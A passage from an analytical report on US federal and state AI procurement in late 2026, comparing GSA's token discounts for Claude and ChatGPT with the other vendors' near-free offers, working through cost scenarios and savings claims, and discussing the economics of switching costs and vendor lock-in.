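If Anthropic charges both governments for seats and tokens, California's terms cost less for a light user and GSA's cost less for a heavy one. On these numbers, the two cost the same when an employee uses $25 worth of tokens a month. If GSA's buyers pay no seat fee, they pay less than California for both users, unless California's seats cover heavy use too. Seats with unlimited use would be an excellent deal for the state, but they seem unlikely for coding agents while vendors are giving up flat fees.

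So the 40% discount is not clearly worse, and it may well be better for software teams. The GSA offer is also open to states, so a Californian department could in principle compare the two prices and order through the cheaper channel. The other states gained more from the October agreement because they can now get a discount without negotiating one. They may not get California's extras, since Anthropic has not said its help for GSA's buyers will be free.

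### Terms that neither side has published

Neither GSA nor Anthropic has said which price the 40% discount applies to. It is probably the list price that Anthropic charges businesses, but GSA is more explicit about some other vendors. In its August 2026 list of OneGov agreements, GSA described a discount from the security company Everfox as 50% off the "commercial list price", and Google's cloud discount as 20% "off list". For Claude, it wrote only "40% discount on tokens". An agency should be able to see a dollar price when it asks for a quote, so the missing base price is mainly a problem for outsiders who want to judge the deal and for officials estimating costs before they approach a seller.

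The second gap could cost agencies more. The discount is a fixed percentage of Anthropic's normal price, and the announcements don't rule out increases in that price before 2029. If Anthropic raised the normal price of a model from $10 to $15 per million tokens, an agency's price would go from $6 to $9. After an increase of two-thirds, the agency would pay what the public pays today. Anthropic has a reason not to do this, because its private customers would face the same increase and can leave more easily than agencies can. Prices could also fall, in which case agencies would automatically pay less. When GSA announced the OpenAI agreement, it promised agencies more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing", but a percentage discount alone doesn't guarantee a stable price.

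The discount appears to cover new models, since GSA says it applies to all Claude models available to the government, without limiting it to those available in October 2026. It is unclear who decides when a model becomes available to the government, and how soon after its commercial release that would happen. The dollar offer is a reason for caution, since it came with a promise of frontier models but left out Opus. Anthropic could also charge more for a new model than for the one it replaces, so an agency that upgraded would pay more even if existing prices stayed the same.

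Nobody has announced a price for February 2029 onwards. The lack of a later price was Ask Sage's first complaint about the dollar offers, and the new agreement only partly addresses it. Agencies now know their discount for 27 months rather than about a year, and going from 40% off to full price would be a much smaller increase than going from $1 to a metered bill. But the federal financial year 2029 starts in October 2028, so the discount covers only its first four months. Agencies normally prepare their budget requests more than a year ahead, so during 2027 they will have to estimate the cost of Claude for the other eight months at a price nobody has set.

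## What OpenAI, Google, xAI and others offered in late 2026

OpenAI settled its new terms nearly seven weeks before Anthropic did. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI and GSA announced a 50% discount on tokens for 27 months from 1 October. GSA called this an "AI 2.0" agreement, the first in a new phase of OneGov, and invited other AI companies to negotiate their own. Of the other companies that had charged a dollar or less in 2025, only Anthropic had made a similar change by December. Google, xAI and Perplexity still charged less than a dollar.

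### OpenAI's half-price agreement

The discount covers ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's API. Agencies don't have to place a minimum order or commit to any spending. OpenAI also waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, so unused accounts cost nothing. For a department with 10,000 users, the fee alone would come to $1.8 million a year.

All three branches of the federal government and state, local and tribal governments can buy on these terms. GSA also lists territories such as Puerto Rico and Guam as eligible, although neither the company nor the agency mentioned them when announcing the deal.

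It is less clear which versions of the models agencies can buy. GSA described the discount as applying to ChatGPT models "including those in FedRAMP-authorized environments", which implies that others qualify too. But Fox Business' *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees*, based partly on a document outlining the deal, reported that the agreement restricts access to authorised environments. Federal agencies need authorised products in any case, but a town council might prefer the ordinary version, because OpenAI charges 10% more for models that developers access through its FedRAMP service.

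The agreement also covers cybersecurity. OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, its advanced service for cyber defenders, at half the commercial price. Agencies can also apply for Daybreak Red, which supports finding and testing ways to exploit software flaws, but they pay full price.

OpenAI also offers help with budgeting, including usage estimates and spending controls. Its examples of government use cover more office work than Anthropic's, and it names the agencies. Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains on literature reviews. But OpenAI didn't give the number of experts or describe a comparison group, so this is no stronger evidence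 than Anthropic's survey of developers in Utah.

### Price protection, usage data and a one-year review

GSA's summary of the agreement reportedly contains three further terms that its press release left out. The only account of them is second-hand, in Bot Mutiny's *GSA Announces OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a small news site's article that drew on GSA's OneGov page.

One is "most-favored pricing" protection, in which a seller promises a customer a price at least as good as the one it gives other customers. If OpenAI sold the same service to a bank at 60% off, GSA could ask for 60% too. The protection's value depends on which customers count for the comparison, which the summary apparently doesn't define. It also depends on GSA finding out about the better price, which is difficult when companies keep their contracts confidential.

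OpenAI must also give GSA data on how much agencies use its products and how much they save. GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or roughly $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it counts as having access, but hasn't explained how it calculated this. An agency that would never have bought ChatGPT at full price didn't save anything by getting it for a dollar. Usage records would at least show which employees were using the tools, though GSA hasn't promised to publish them.

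The third term is a progress review after one year, which would fall around October 2027. GSA could use it to ask for a better discount or more security approvals. Nothing in Bot Mutiny's account suggests that GSA can force a change at that point, or that OpenAI can withdraw.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic accepted similar terms. If it did, California's half-price seats would test the price protection, but GSA and Anthropic would first have to agree on how to compare a discount on seats with one on tokens.

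### The offers that still cost less than a dollar

Google has twice extended its offer of Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. The first extension, in September, moved the end date to 15 November. That date passed without a replacement, and two days later GSA changed its website to show 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Agencies had even less notice than Claude's customers did in October. Google declined to comment, and GSA didn't immediately respond.

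In the summer of 2026 the reseller Carahsoft was telling Gemini customers that they "must renew at a per user price" after the promotion, according to the trade publication FedScoop, but it gave no figure. Google could still change its pricing model, as OpenAI did. Carahsoft had also described ChatGPT's later pricing as based on the number of users, and OpenAI then switched to charging by tokens.

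xAI still charges $0.42 for each department, agency or bureau. GSA now lists the product as Grok for Government Teams, and GSA has given 14 March 2027 as the end date. Perplexity's price is still $0.25 per agency, also until March. Neither company has needed an extension because both signed 18-month deals in 2025.

The Gemini, Grok and Perplexity offers are for federal agencies only, so a state or city that wants a OneGov discount on a leading chatbot has to choose between Claude and ChatGPT. The three offers expire within about a month of each other. Unless the vendors extend them again, agencies using these products will have to find money for a new price halfway through the financial year.

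### Microsoft, Amazon and a small newcomer

Agencies had until September 2026 to opt in to Microsoft's offer, and GSA's current table of AI products doesn't include Copilot. An agency that joined in the final month could still have Copilot free until about September 2027. Some of the other discounts, including 20% off Azure and 25% off the G5 office plan, last up to three years.

Amazon's offer has not changed, and its shared credits remain available until the end of 2028.

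GSA also added a much smaller supplier. Konkel (2026) reported in October, in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, that (US)AI, a Maryland firm, would discount its software licences and pilot projects until 30 September 2028. Despite the nearly identical name, the company is separate from USAi, GSA's own platform for testing models.

The table shows what vendors offered in December 2026. As of 1 December, GSA had last updated its list of AI prices on 25 November.

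| Vendor and product | Price | End date | Eligible buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | 40% off tokens | 31 January 2029 | Federal, state, local, tribal, territorial |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT, Codex and API | 50% off tokens, no licence fee | 31 December 2028 | Federal, state, local, tribal, territorial |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027 | Federal |
| xAI, Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | March 2027 | Federal |
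| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |
| Microsoft, 365 Copilot | Free for up to 12 months with the G5 plan | Opt-in due to close September 2026 | Federal customers with Enterprise Agreements |
| Amazon, cloud services and training | Up to $1 billion in shared credits | 31 December 2028 | Federal civilian |
| (US)AI, software licences and pilots | Discounted | 30 September 2028 | Government customers |
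| GSA, USAi | Platform fee plus usage costs | None listed | Federal |

### Why 50% off is not always cheaper than 40% off

OpenAI's 50% discount is larger than Anthropic's 40%, but the two companies' list prices also differ. If a task costs A at Anthropic's list price and B at OpenAI's, an agency pays 0.6A for Claude or 0.5B for ChatGPT after the discounts. Claude is therefore cheaper when A is less than five-sixths of B, or about 83%.

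The companies' top models are close to that threshold. Anthropic's strongest widely available model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra, the model it named when announcing the GSA deal, at $10 and $50. Anthropic's list prices are 80% of OpenAI's for both.

Suppose a task takes 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens whichever model does it, about what a coding agent might use to work through a large program. The table also includes Fable 5.1 (the previous version of Claude) and GPT-6 Sol (a cheaper OpenAI model).

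| Model | Cost at list price | Discount | Agency pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $16.00 | 40% | $9.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $20.00 | 50% | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $20.00 | 40% | $12.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $4.00 | 50% | $2.00 |

On these assumptions, Fable 5.2 is 4% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, despite Anthropic's smaller discount. Fable 5.1, which had the same list price as GPT-6 Astra, would have cost 20% more. Anthropic became the cheaper vendor by cutting the price of one model, and OpenAI could reverse that. OpenAI has already released a newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have a different price.

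This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that both models use the same number of tokens. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and some models write much more than others before reaching an answer. If Claude used 5% more tokens than GPT-6 Astra on this task, it would cost $10.08 and lose its price advantage. An agency can only find out which model costs less by running its own work through both and comparing the bills.

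The price gap can widen when a model receives the same text repeatedly, as often happens when coding agents resend files. Vendors charge less for text that they have stored, or "cached", from an earlier request. Rereading cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens with Fable 5.2 and $1 with GPT-6 Astra. Both companies charge 1.25 times the input price to store the text, though for Anthropic this is the rate for short-term storage. If an agent stores 1 million tokens, rereads them ten times and writes 200,000 tokens, Fable 5.2 costs $12.00 and GPT-6 Astra $16.25 after each vendor's discount. This assumes that both discounts apply to cached tokens, which seems likely because both cover token use generally.

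OpenAI looks better for work that doesn't need a top model. GPT-6 Sol has a list price of $2 per million input tokens, while Anthropic's published cache rates imply a list price of $4 for Opus 5.5, one of its cheaper models. With government discounts, an agency would pay $1.00 for Sol and $2.40 for Opus. Which is better value depends on how well each does the job. OpenAI uses Sol as the standard GPT-6 model in ChatGPT and reserves Astra for the "Pro" setting, so most everyday questions should be billed at the lower rate.

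In the example above, moving the task from GPT-6 Astra to Sol saves $8, while choosing between Astra and Fable 5.2 changes the bill by 40 cents. Agencies worried about cost should probably spend more time deciding which tasks need an expensive model than comparing the two headline discounts.

Surcharges make little difference to the price comparison if both vendors apply them. OpenAI's 10% charge for its FedRAMP service would raise the GPT-6 Astra bill to $11.00. Anthropic charges 10% more for API customers who require processing in the United States, which would raise the Fable 5.2 bill to $10.56. If an agency had to pay only one of the surcharges, the cheaper vendor could change.

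### Competition on security, cloud access and bundles

A vendor without security approval can be ruled out whatever its price. xAI implicitly acknowledged this in 2025 when it offered a separate route to versions that met federal standards. Google has an advantage because its deal includes cloud products with FedRAMP High authorisation. A tax or health agency might reasonably pay thousands of dollars for an approved product even when an unapproved one costs 42 cents.

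Many agencies also want to use models through their existing cloud provider, because their data and security controls are already there. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. GPT-6 Astra is available on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, according to the price tracker CloudPrice.

Neither government discount clearly applies to these services yet. Anthropic has promised to extend its discount to cloud providers. GSA lists "supported cloud marketplaces" among the ways to order from OpenAI, but OpenAI limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage". Most likely, an agency can buy OpenAI's own service through a cloud company's marketplace, but gets no discount when Amazon or Microsoft runs the model. An agency that plans to build its tools on Bedrock should ask whether the discount applies before budgeting for half price.

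Google and Microsoft can also discount products that OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell. Google's agreement includes 20% off its own "first-party" cloud services, on top of the earlier 71% discount on Workspace. The cloud discount therefore probably excludes Claude, even when an agency runs Claude on Google's cloud. That would give the agency a financial reason to choose Gemini, apart from Gemini's own price.

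The Transportation Department chose Google Workspace for email and documents under a five-year, $89 million contract, which Google and Carahsoft executives said the OneGov savings had made possible, FedScoop reported. The contract is worth almost $18 million a year, while the department could get Gemini for 47 cents. Google could give Gemini away for a long time if doing so helped it win a few more contracts of that size. But there is no direct evidence that the Gemini offer won this one, and the department had other reasons to want a cheaper office suite.

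### Permitted uses and the Pentagon

The conditions a vendor places on its models have mattered more to the Defense Department than list prices. In June 2025 the department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. By July 2026 GenAI.mil, the department's platform for using commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users, according to Nextgov.

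The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the agreement also limited surveillance and the use of force, so the two companies' stated positions were closer than the outcome suggests. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should decide what the military may do with a model, and a larger discount would not have settled that.

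Most civilian agencies are unlikely to run into such limits when they summarise documents or write code. Law enforcement and immigration agencies might, so it would help them to read each vendor's usage policy before comparing prices per token.

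## What agencies pay under usage-based pricing

A discount on tokens fixes only one of the five numbers that determine an agency's bill:

annual bill = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × list price per token × (1 − discount)

The vendor sets the list price, and GSA negotiated the discount. The agency decides how many employees can use the model and has some influence over how often they do. It has the least control over the number of tokens per task, which varies the most and depends on the work, the model and how many steps the model takes.

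### A worked example for 10,000 employees

Suppose an agency gives its 10,000 employees Claude Fable 5.2 at Anthropic's list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Each employee asks ten questions a day for 220 working days. An average question uses 2,000 input tokens, including any attached text, and 500 output tokens. These usage figures are invented, so an agency would need to replace them with its own.

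Each question costs 3.6 cents at list price, or an average of $14.40 per million tokens. The staff ask 22 million questions a year, which would cost $792,000 without a discount. With 40% off, the agency pays $475,200, or just under $4 per employee per month.

AI agents cost more than standard chatbots because they use more tokens per task. In March, Gartner (2026) estimated that they need 5 to 30 times as many. The table applies both ends of that range to the example and leaves everything else unchanged.

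| Type of use | Tokens per task | Annual bill at list price | Annual bill with 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2,500 | $792,000 | $475,200 |
| Agents, 5 times the tokens | 12,500 | $3,960,000 | $2,376,000 |
| Agents, 30 times the tokens | 75,000 | $23,760,000 | $14,256,000 |

If tokens per task rise fivefold, an agency with the 40% discount pays three times what chat would have cost at list price. The 40% discount offsets an increase in token use of up to two-thirds, and OpenAI's 50% discount offsets up to a doubling.

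The agent rows probably overstate the cost for most offices. An employee might give an agent one long task instead of asking eight short questions, and cached text is billed at a lower rate. If an agent in the fivefold case stored 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, reread them four times at $0.20 per million and wrote 2,500 tokens, the agency would pay about $1.6 million a year instead of $2.4 million. That is still twice the undiscounted chat bill.

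### Fees for each user

The example leaves out the seat fee, which could exceed the whole chat bill. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, Anthropic has charged businesses $10 per user per month for Claude's chat application and $20 for Claude Code since May 2026. Tokens cost extra, and Anthropic's help pages for Claude Enterprise state that "Usage isn't included in the seat fee", as quoted in TechFinitive's *Claude token fees end the era of all-you-can-eat AI*.

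It is still unclear whether agencies pay this fee as well. At $10 a month each, 10,000 users would cost $1.2 million a year, while the token discount in the chat example saves only $316,800. An agency that mainly wants chat should therefore ask about the seat fee before considering the discount.

If California's half-price seats follow the commercial plan, the state saves $5 or $10 per user per month and pays full price for tokens. That would be worth much less than half off the whole bill. They probably do follow it, since California announced the deal in June, after Anthropic had changed its pricing.

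The 40% discount is larger than what businesses get. Under the old plan, Forrester reports, businesses typically received 10% to 15% off API prices, and under the new plan they get no discount. Usage-based pricing is also cheaper for light users. A standard seat used to cost $40 a month, so 10,000 seats would have cost $4.8 million a year. The chat users in the example would cost about $1.7 million, including the seat fee.

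### Warnings about unpredictable bills

Forrester's main concern in its August 2026 analysis was that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost, so an organisation that adopts AI successfully may also exceed its budget. The large coding task in the earlier comparison of Claude and ChatGPT costs an agency $9.60 after the discount. If 100 developers each ran ten such tasks a day, the tasks would cost about $2.1 million a year, more than four times the chat bill for all 10,000 employees.

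Forrester's clients had complained about the change, and some thought Anthropic had presented a price increase for heavy users as a benefit. But Forrester concluded that Anthropic was following the rest of the market, where customers increasingly pay separately for access and use. Much of Forrester's advice is for customers who commit to a level of spending in advance and may overestimate their needs. That advice doesn't apply to agencies buying through GSA, because neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI agreement requires a commitment. Agencies still have to forecast their use to request a budget.

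The Gartner warning that Wilkinson cited in reporting the Claude agreement is about software teams. In a June press release, Gartner (2026) predicted that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It said that costs are hard to forecast because many vendors of coding agents don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. An agency that uses Claude to summarise correspondence has less reason to worry.

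Gartner gave no salary figure or calculation for its prediction. A developer running the ten daily tasks described above would use $35,200 worth of tokens a year at list price. Matching a salary of $120,000, for example, would take about 3.4 times as much use. This is possible for people who run several agents at once, but it seems high for the average developer.

In August, Gartner (2026) also forecast that the computing cost of each agentic workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028, as companies use cheaper models to run longer and more complicated processes. In March it had predicted that providers' cost of running a very large model would fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, but that customers wouldn't receive all of the savings. The two forecasts are compatible because the price per token can fall while the number of tokens per task rises. If the list price halved and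 tokens per task rose fivefold, an agency with a 40% discount would pay one and a half times its original undiscounted bill.

McKinsey's October 2026 warning is the most relevant to agencies but also the hardest to check, because Blake (2026), in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End*, summarised it without giving the report's title. According to Blake, McKinsey expects agencies to move from dollar deals to commercial prices through 2027, and advises them to budget at unsubsidised prices and set hard spending limits. Blake also mentions agents using 5 to 30 times as many tokens. Gartner gave the same range in March, so both figures probably come from one estimate.

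In an article in its quarterly, McKinsey writes, without reference to government, that the same task can use very different numbers of tokens and different models each time. Based on its own experience, presumably with clients, it says companies that manage their AI use carefully can save 20% to 30%.

All three firms sell advice to organisations worried about technology costs. Forrester's post ends by inviting readers to book a session on AI cost management, and Gartner's June release advertises a conference and describes the firm as "the world authority on AI". This commercial interest is a reason to discount their more dramatic forecasts, but their basic claim follows from the formula. Other advisers have given similar warnings. Analysys Mason (2026) wrote of "AI bill shock" in July, and *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026) described two new consulting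 reports on whether AI spending is sustainable.

### Usage limits and the Army's token pool

GSA has responded to concerns about cost by saying that the new pricing "scales with actual use", Wilkinson reported. It does, which benefits an agency whose staff rarely open the tool, but this doesn't help a budget officer who has to estimate that use a year or more ahead.

GSA warns buyers that usage costs "can grow quickly" without monitoring. It recommends setting limits, reviewing usage regularly and starting with a small group of users. A small trial would also let an agency measure tasks per user and tokens per task, the two numbers that are hardest for it to guess. Figures from the year of the $1 offer may be too low, at least for Claude, because that offer excluded the Opus models and agencies may now use AI agents more.

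A limit makes an agency's bill more predictable, but staff can't be sure they will have access when they need it. Federal officials have a strong reason to accept this, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids them to spend more than Congress has provided. If an agency sets one shared limit for everyone, its developers could use up the allowance and leave its caseworkers without a tool they rely on. Separate limits for each team would avoid this but require more administration.

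*US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that Army personnel had used up their token allowance faster than expected. The Army's chief information officer had announced unlimited tokens in May, and the pool had run out by mid-June, according to an internal email quoted in *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn't* (Weisberger, 2026).

Weisberger says the annual pool is 100 million tokens, which can't be right if these are ordinary tokens. In the chat example, that many would cover 40,000 questions, less than half a day's use for 10,000 people, and cost $1,440 at list price. Either the figure is wrong or the Army's supplier used "token" to mean some larger unit of its own.

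The Army had bought a fixed amount in advance, so it lost access instead of receiving a larger bill. Its experience is weak evidence about prices under the GSA agreements, but it shows that a large government organisation can badly misjudge demand, particularly after encouraging staff to use AI as much as they like.

### What agencies have spent so far

Very little public evidence shows what agencies pay for tokens. The Claude discount began in November 2026 and OpenAI's in October, and no agency appears to have published a bill under either. Contract records from the year before are almost useless for measuring demand because so many employees had access for a dollar or less per agency.

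In May 2026, GSA official Birgit Smeltzer said agencies had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov's AI offers, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. At a dollar each, 120 orders would come to $120. Some agencies also bought credits or support, but GSA hasn't disclosed how much they spent on these or how many people used each product. In August, Smeltzer referred to offers that "may not have taken flight so much", so demand was probably uneven.

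Vendors almost certainly have much better data. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected them to bring usage records to the renewal talks and show what serving each agency had cost them. GSA may have seen such figures in private. The agreements it announced in autumn 2026 give a percentage off the vendor's price but no information about its costs.

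The broadest public count of federal AI contracts is the Brookings Institution's *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). It covers 1,743 contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and mentioned AI in their descriptions. Agencies had obligated (formally committed) $7.2 billion under these contracts, compared with $675 million in the previous batch, which covered January 2022 to September 2023. The later period's greater length accounts for only a small part of the increase.

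The contracts' potential value was far higher, at $91.8 billion. This is what agencies could spend if they used every option and placed every possible order. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of it. All other agencies together had about $1 billion, including $138 million at the Department of Health and Human Services and $45 million at NASA.

These figures don't measure spending on chatbots or tokens, because the search would miss an order described simply as "software licences" but count the full value of a large defence contract that included some AI. Much of the potential value is in contracts priced order by order, so the totals include a good deal of money that agencies may never spend. The data also end six months before the first of the new token discounts.

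Future contract records may not be much clearer. An agency will often commit a round sum to a reseller and draw on it over the year, so the record will show the amount set aside, not the tokens used. If an order combines Claude with other software, the record would not show even the amount set aside for Claude. Consumption reports show the tokens used, but agencies have no general duty to publish them.

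### Fees for USAi

GSA's own platform, USAi, also now charges for use without publishing its prices. GSA launched it in August 2025 as a free service where other agencies could try models from several companies. Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported in April that free access would end. According to MeriTalk, GSA's budget document for the 2027 financial year describes a "cost-recoverable model". GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told MeriTalk in May that the agency was still working out with its customers what such a model would look like.

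The change came shortly before that financial year began. Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reported on 2 September that GSA's website now listed a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". This means an agency pays GSA to run the service and reimburses it for whatever the models cost. GSA did not respond to Will's request for details, and its price table still gives no amounts.

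By late October, GSA was explaining why agencies should pay for USAi. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture work, said that the platform spares agencies months of procurement and security approval, and that GSA handles the "boring" work, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). He also said GSA was focused on passing on the OneGov savings. If GSA passes them on in full, an agency should pay the same discounted price for tokens as it would outside USAi, plus the platform fee.

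That could be a good deal for a small agency without the staff to approve and test several products itself. A department that has already approved Claude or ChatGPT would gain less. Outsiders don't know the size of the fee, so they can't tell whether the benefit outweighs it.

### Testing the savings estimates

Anthropic's announcement puts the savings from its agreement at $1 billion. It doesn't say who made the estimate, how they calculated it, what period it covers or whether it includes states and cities. The simplest interpretation is that $1 billion is 40% of expected use at list price. Governments would then use $2.5 billion worth of Claude and pay $1.5 billion for it.

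Over the 27 months of the agreement, $1.5 billion comes to about $670 million a year. Reaching that amount at the rate in the chat example would require 14 million users, or about 60% of everyone who works for a US government at any level. But it would take only about 32,000 developers running ten large coding tasks a day. The estimate is therefore plausible only if governments use agents heavily, or if Anthropic calculated it in some other way.

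The sum also exceeds the potential value of all the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues found outside the Defense Department over two and a half years. The comparison is rough because their study missed many software orders and didn't cover states. Still, Anthropic's figure appears to depend on very fast growth in spending.

GSA's record is another reason to be careful with forecasts. GSA estimated that the Microsoft agreement alone would save $3.1 billion. A year later, it put the savings from all OneGov agreements since the programme began at $1.68 billion, a little over half as much. Some agencies may have joined the Microsoft offer late, so some of the estimated savings may still come.

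The AI agreements account for about $1.4 billion of that total, or $400 per employee with access. Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* puts the usual commercial price of an AI platform at $20 to $35 per user per month, or $240 to $420 a year. GSA's figure is therefore close to what agencies would have paid for a year's commercial licence for every employee with access. GSA has not published its method, but it may have calculated the figure this way.

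If that is the method, it almost certainly overstates the savings. Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees had planned to buy 1,000 licences at $30 a month, but instead gets access for everyone for $1. It saves $3.6 million a year compared with list price, but only $360,000 compared with what it had planned to spend. The $3.24 million difference is the list price of licences for the other 9,000 employees, who may benefit from the tool but whose licences the agency had not planned to buy.

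A vendor can report savings from a percentage discount even when an agency spends more because of it. An agency that would have used $100,000 worth of tokens at full price might use twice as much because of the 40% discount. It would then pay $120,000 for tokens with a list price of $200,000. The vendor could report a saving of $80,000, although the agency would be spending $20,000 more than it would have without the discount.

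The agency still saves $40,000 on the tokens it would have bought anyway. It also gets another $100,000 worth of tokens at list price for $60,000. Because it wasn't willing to pay full price for these, they are presumably worth between $60,000 and $100,000 to it. The total benefit is therefore between $40,000 and $80,000, and the vendor's figure is the upper limit. The possible overstatement is much larger for a dollar offer, because the discount is nearly the whole list price.

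Neither GSA nor Anthropic cited an independent audit of its figure. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI must give GSA data on savings. That data could be better evidence, but the savings will depend on the price OpenAI compares against, and a seller has a strong incentive to use its own list price. GSA could get a more realistic comparison by asking agencies what they had budgeted for AI before they learned of the discount.

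## Why AI companies discount to governments

A company that sells an AI model to a whole department for a dollar must expect to gain something else from the sale. Economists' standard explanation for such prices is that the vendor gives up money early and recovers it once the customer would find it expensive to leave. This fits the AI deals fairly well, but so do several less worrying explanations, and the public evidence only partly distinguishes between them.

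### Switching costs and introductory prices

Much of the theory comes from the Oxford economist Paul Klemperer. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), he argued that products which are interchangeable before a purchase may not be afterwards, because the customer then faces a cost to switch. Vendors expect to profit from this later, so they compete hard for market share while a market is young. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), he explained that a switching cost arises whenever a customer makes an investment in one seller that it would have to repeat with another. For an agency using AI, such investments could include security approval, staff training and software written for one company's API.

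*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the simplest model. Two identical vendors compete for a customer who will buy in each of two years, and neither can commit in the first year to a price for the second. Suppose serving the customer costs either vendor $500 a year, and switching vendors costs the customer $200. In the second year, the rival can't profitably charge less than $500, so the current vendor can charge just under $700 and keep the customer. Both vendors foresee this $200 profit, so they bid the first-year price down to $300.

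At 10% interest, $200 next year is worth about $182 today, so the first-year price would fall only to $318. A vendor that thought the customer had a 50% chance of leaving anyway would cut the price by only half as much.

Ignoring interest, the customer pays $1,000 over the two years, the same as if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer don't consider the low first price predatory here, because competition forces the seller to give its later profit to the customer in advance.

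The model assumes that switching vendors is costly and that the vendor is free to set the later price. If vendors could commit to both years' prices at the start, they would compete on the total, and the switching cost would give them no power. The model holds even if the customer foresees the $700 price, because the other vendor would charge the same.

Buyers' foresight matters more when vendors differ or when buyers can keep their own switching costs down. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, found that buyers respond less to a low price now if they expect a vendor with a large market share to charge more later. Government buyers may have less reason to look ahead than a company spending its own money, because the officials who accept a low first-year price may have left their posts before the higher bills arrive.

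A two-year example also exaggerates the later increase. Farrell and Klemperer describe a version that lasts many years, with new vendors continually entering and offering introductory prices. With the same $500 cost of service and $200 switching cost, and 10% interest, a customer who stays pays $318 in the first year and about $518 in every later year. The current vendor can't charge more, because the customer could spend $200 on switching and get a newcomer's $318 price. The vendor recovers its first-year loss through a premium of about $18 a year, so lock-in can result in a small, lasting difference in price.

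These models probably make switching costs look less harmful than they are. According to Klemperer, most richer models suggest that switching costs raise profits and leave society worse off, although he found little convincing evidence from real markets. One problem is that a vendor can't easily set a price below zero, because it would attract customers who take the money and leave. The dollar offers were already close to zero, so a vendor that wanted to offer agencies more had to add time or services. xAI added both, with an 18-month term and help from its engineers.

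Low early prices can also distort how much a customer uses. Klemperer's example is a printer that sells below cost but needs expensive ink, so people buy too many printers and print too little. An agency that gives every employee a chatbot for a dollar and later rations tokens would be doing something similar. Farrell and Klemperer add that a vendor can exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality instead of raising prices, and a discount does not prevent this.

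Greenstein's 1993 study of federal mainframe purchases in the 1970s found that agencies were likely to buy again from their existing vendor, even after allowing for other factors that might have matched the two. Switching costs were a likely reason, since changing mainframes could mean rewriting an agency's programs. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft letters can try another one the same afternoon, so the study is better evidence about agencies that build software on a model than about those that only chat with it.

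### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The best documented recent example is Microsoft's response to a series of cyberattacks on the federal government. In one, known as SolarWinds, Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from federal agencies. President Biden asked large technology companies for help in the summer of 2021, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. The investigative newsroom ProPublica later interviewed eight former Microsoft employees about what the company hoped to gain.

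Microsoft gave agencies the advanced security features of its G5 plan free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them and train staff. Many federal employees were on the G3 plan, and the retail price of G5 was almost 60% higher. Microsoft had spent years trying to sell the upgrade to agencies that already bought some of the same functions from other suppliers.

The consultants were an important part of the plan. Few agencies had taken up an earlier free trial of a Microsoft auditing tool, and Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said customers often don't use free software because installing it and retraining staff is so much trouble. Once consultants had done that work, agencies would have to undo it to leave Microsoft.

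The free periods ended in 2022 and 2023. According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that had accepted the offer then began paying for G5, including all the military services. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did too. The sales staff also expected the upgrades to increase agencies' use of Azure, which charges for storage and computing power.

Microsoft's salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping other companies' security products, which they said were redundant once an agency had G5. Executives at two security companies, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica that they had lost federal work after the deals. Sondhi, who had by then joined Trellix and so had an interest in criticizing Microsoft, said a typical upgrade could displace half a dozen vendors or more.

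Microsoft said its only goal had been to meet an urgent request from the administration. Steve Faehl, security leader for its federal business, said that agencies had been free to use other vendors and that Microsoft had no guarantee they would pay when the offer ended. He said customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products but declined to name them.

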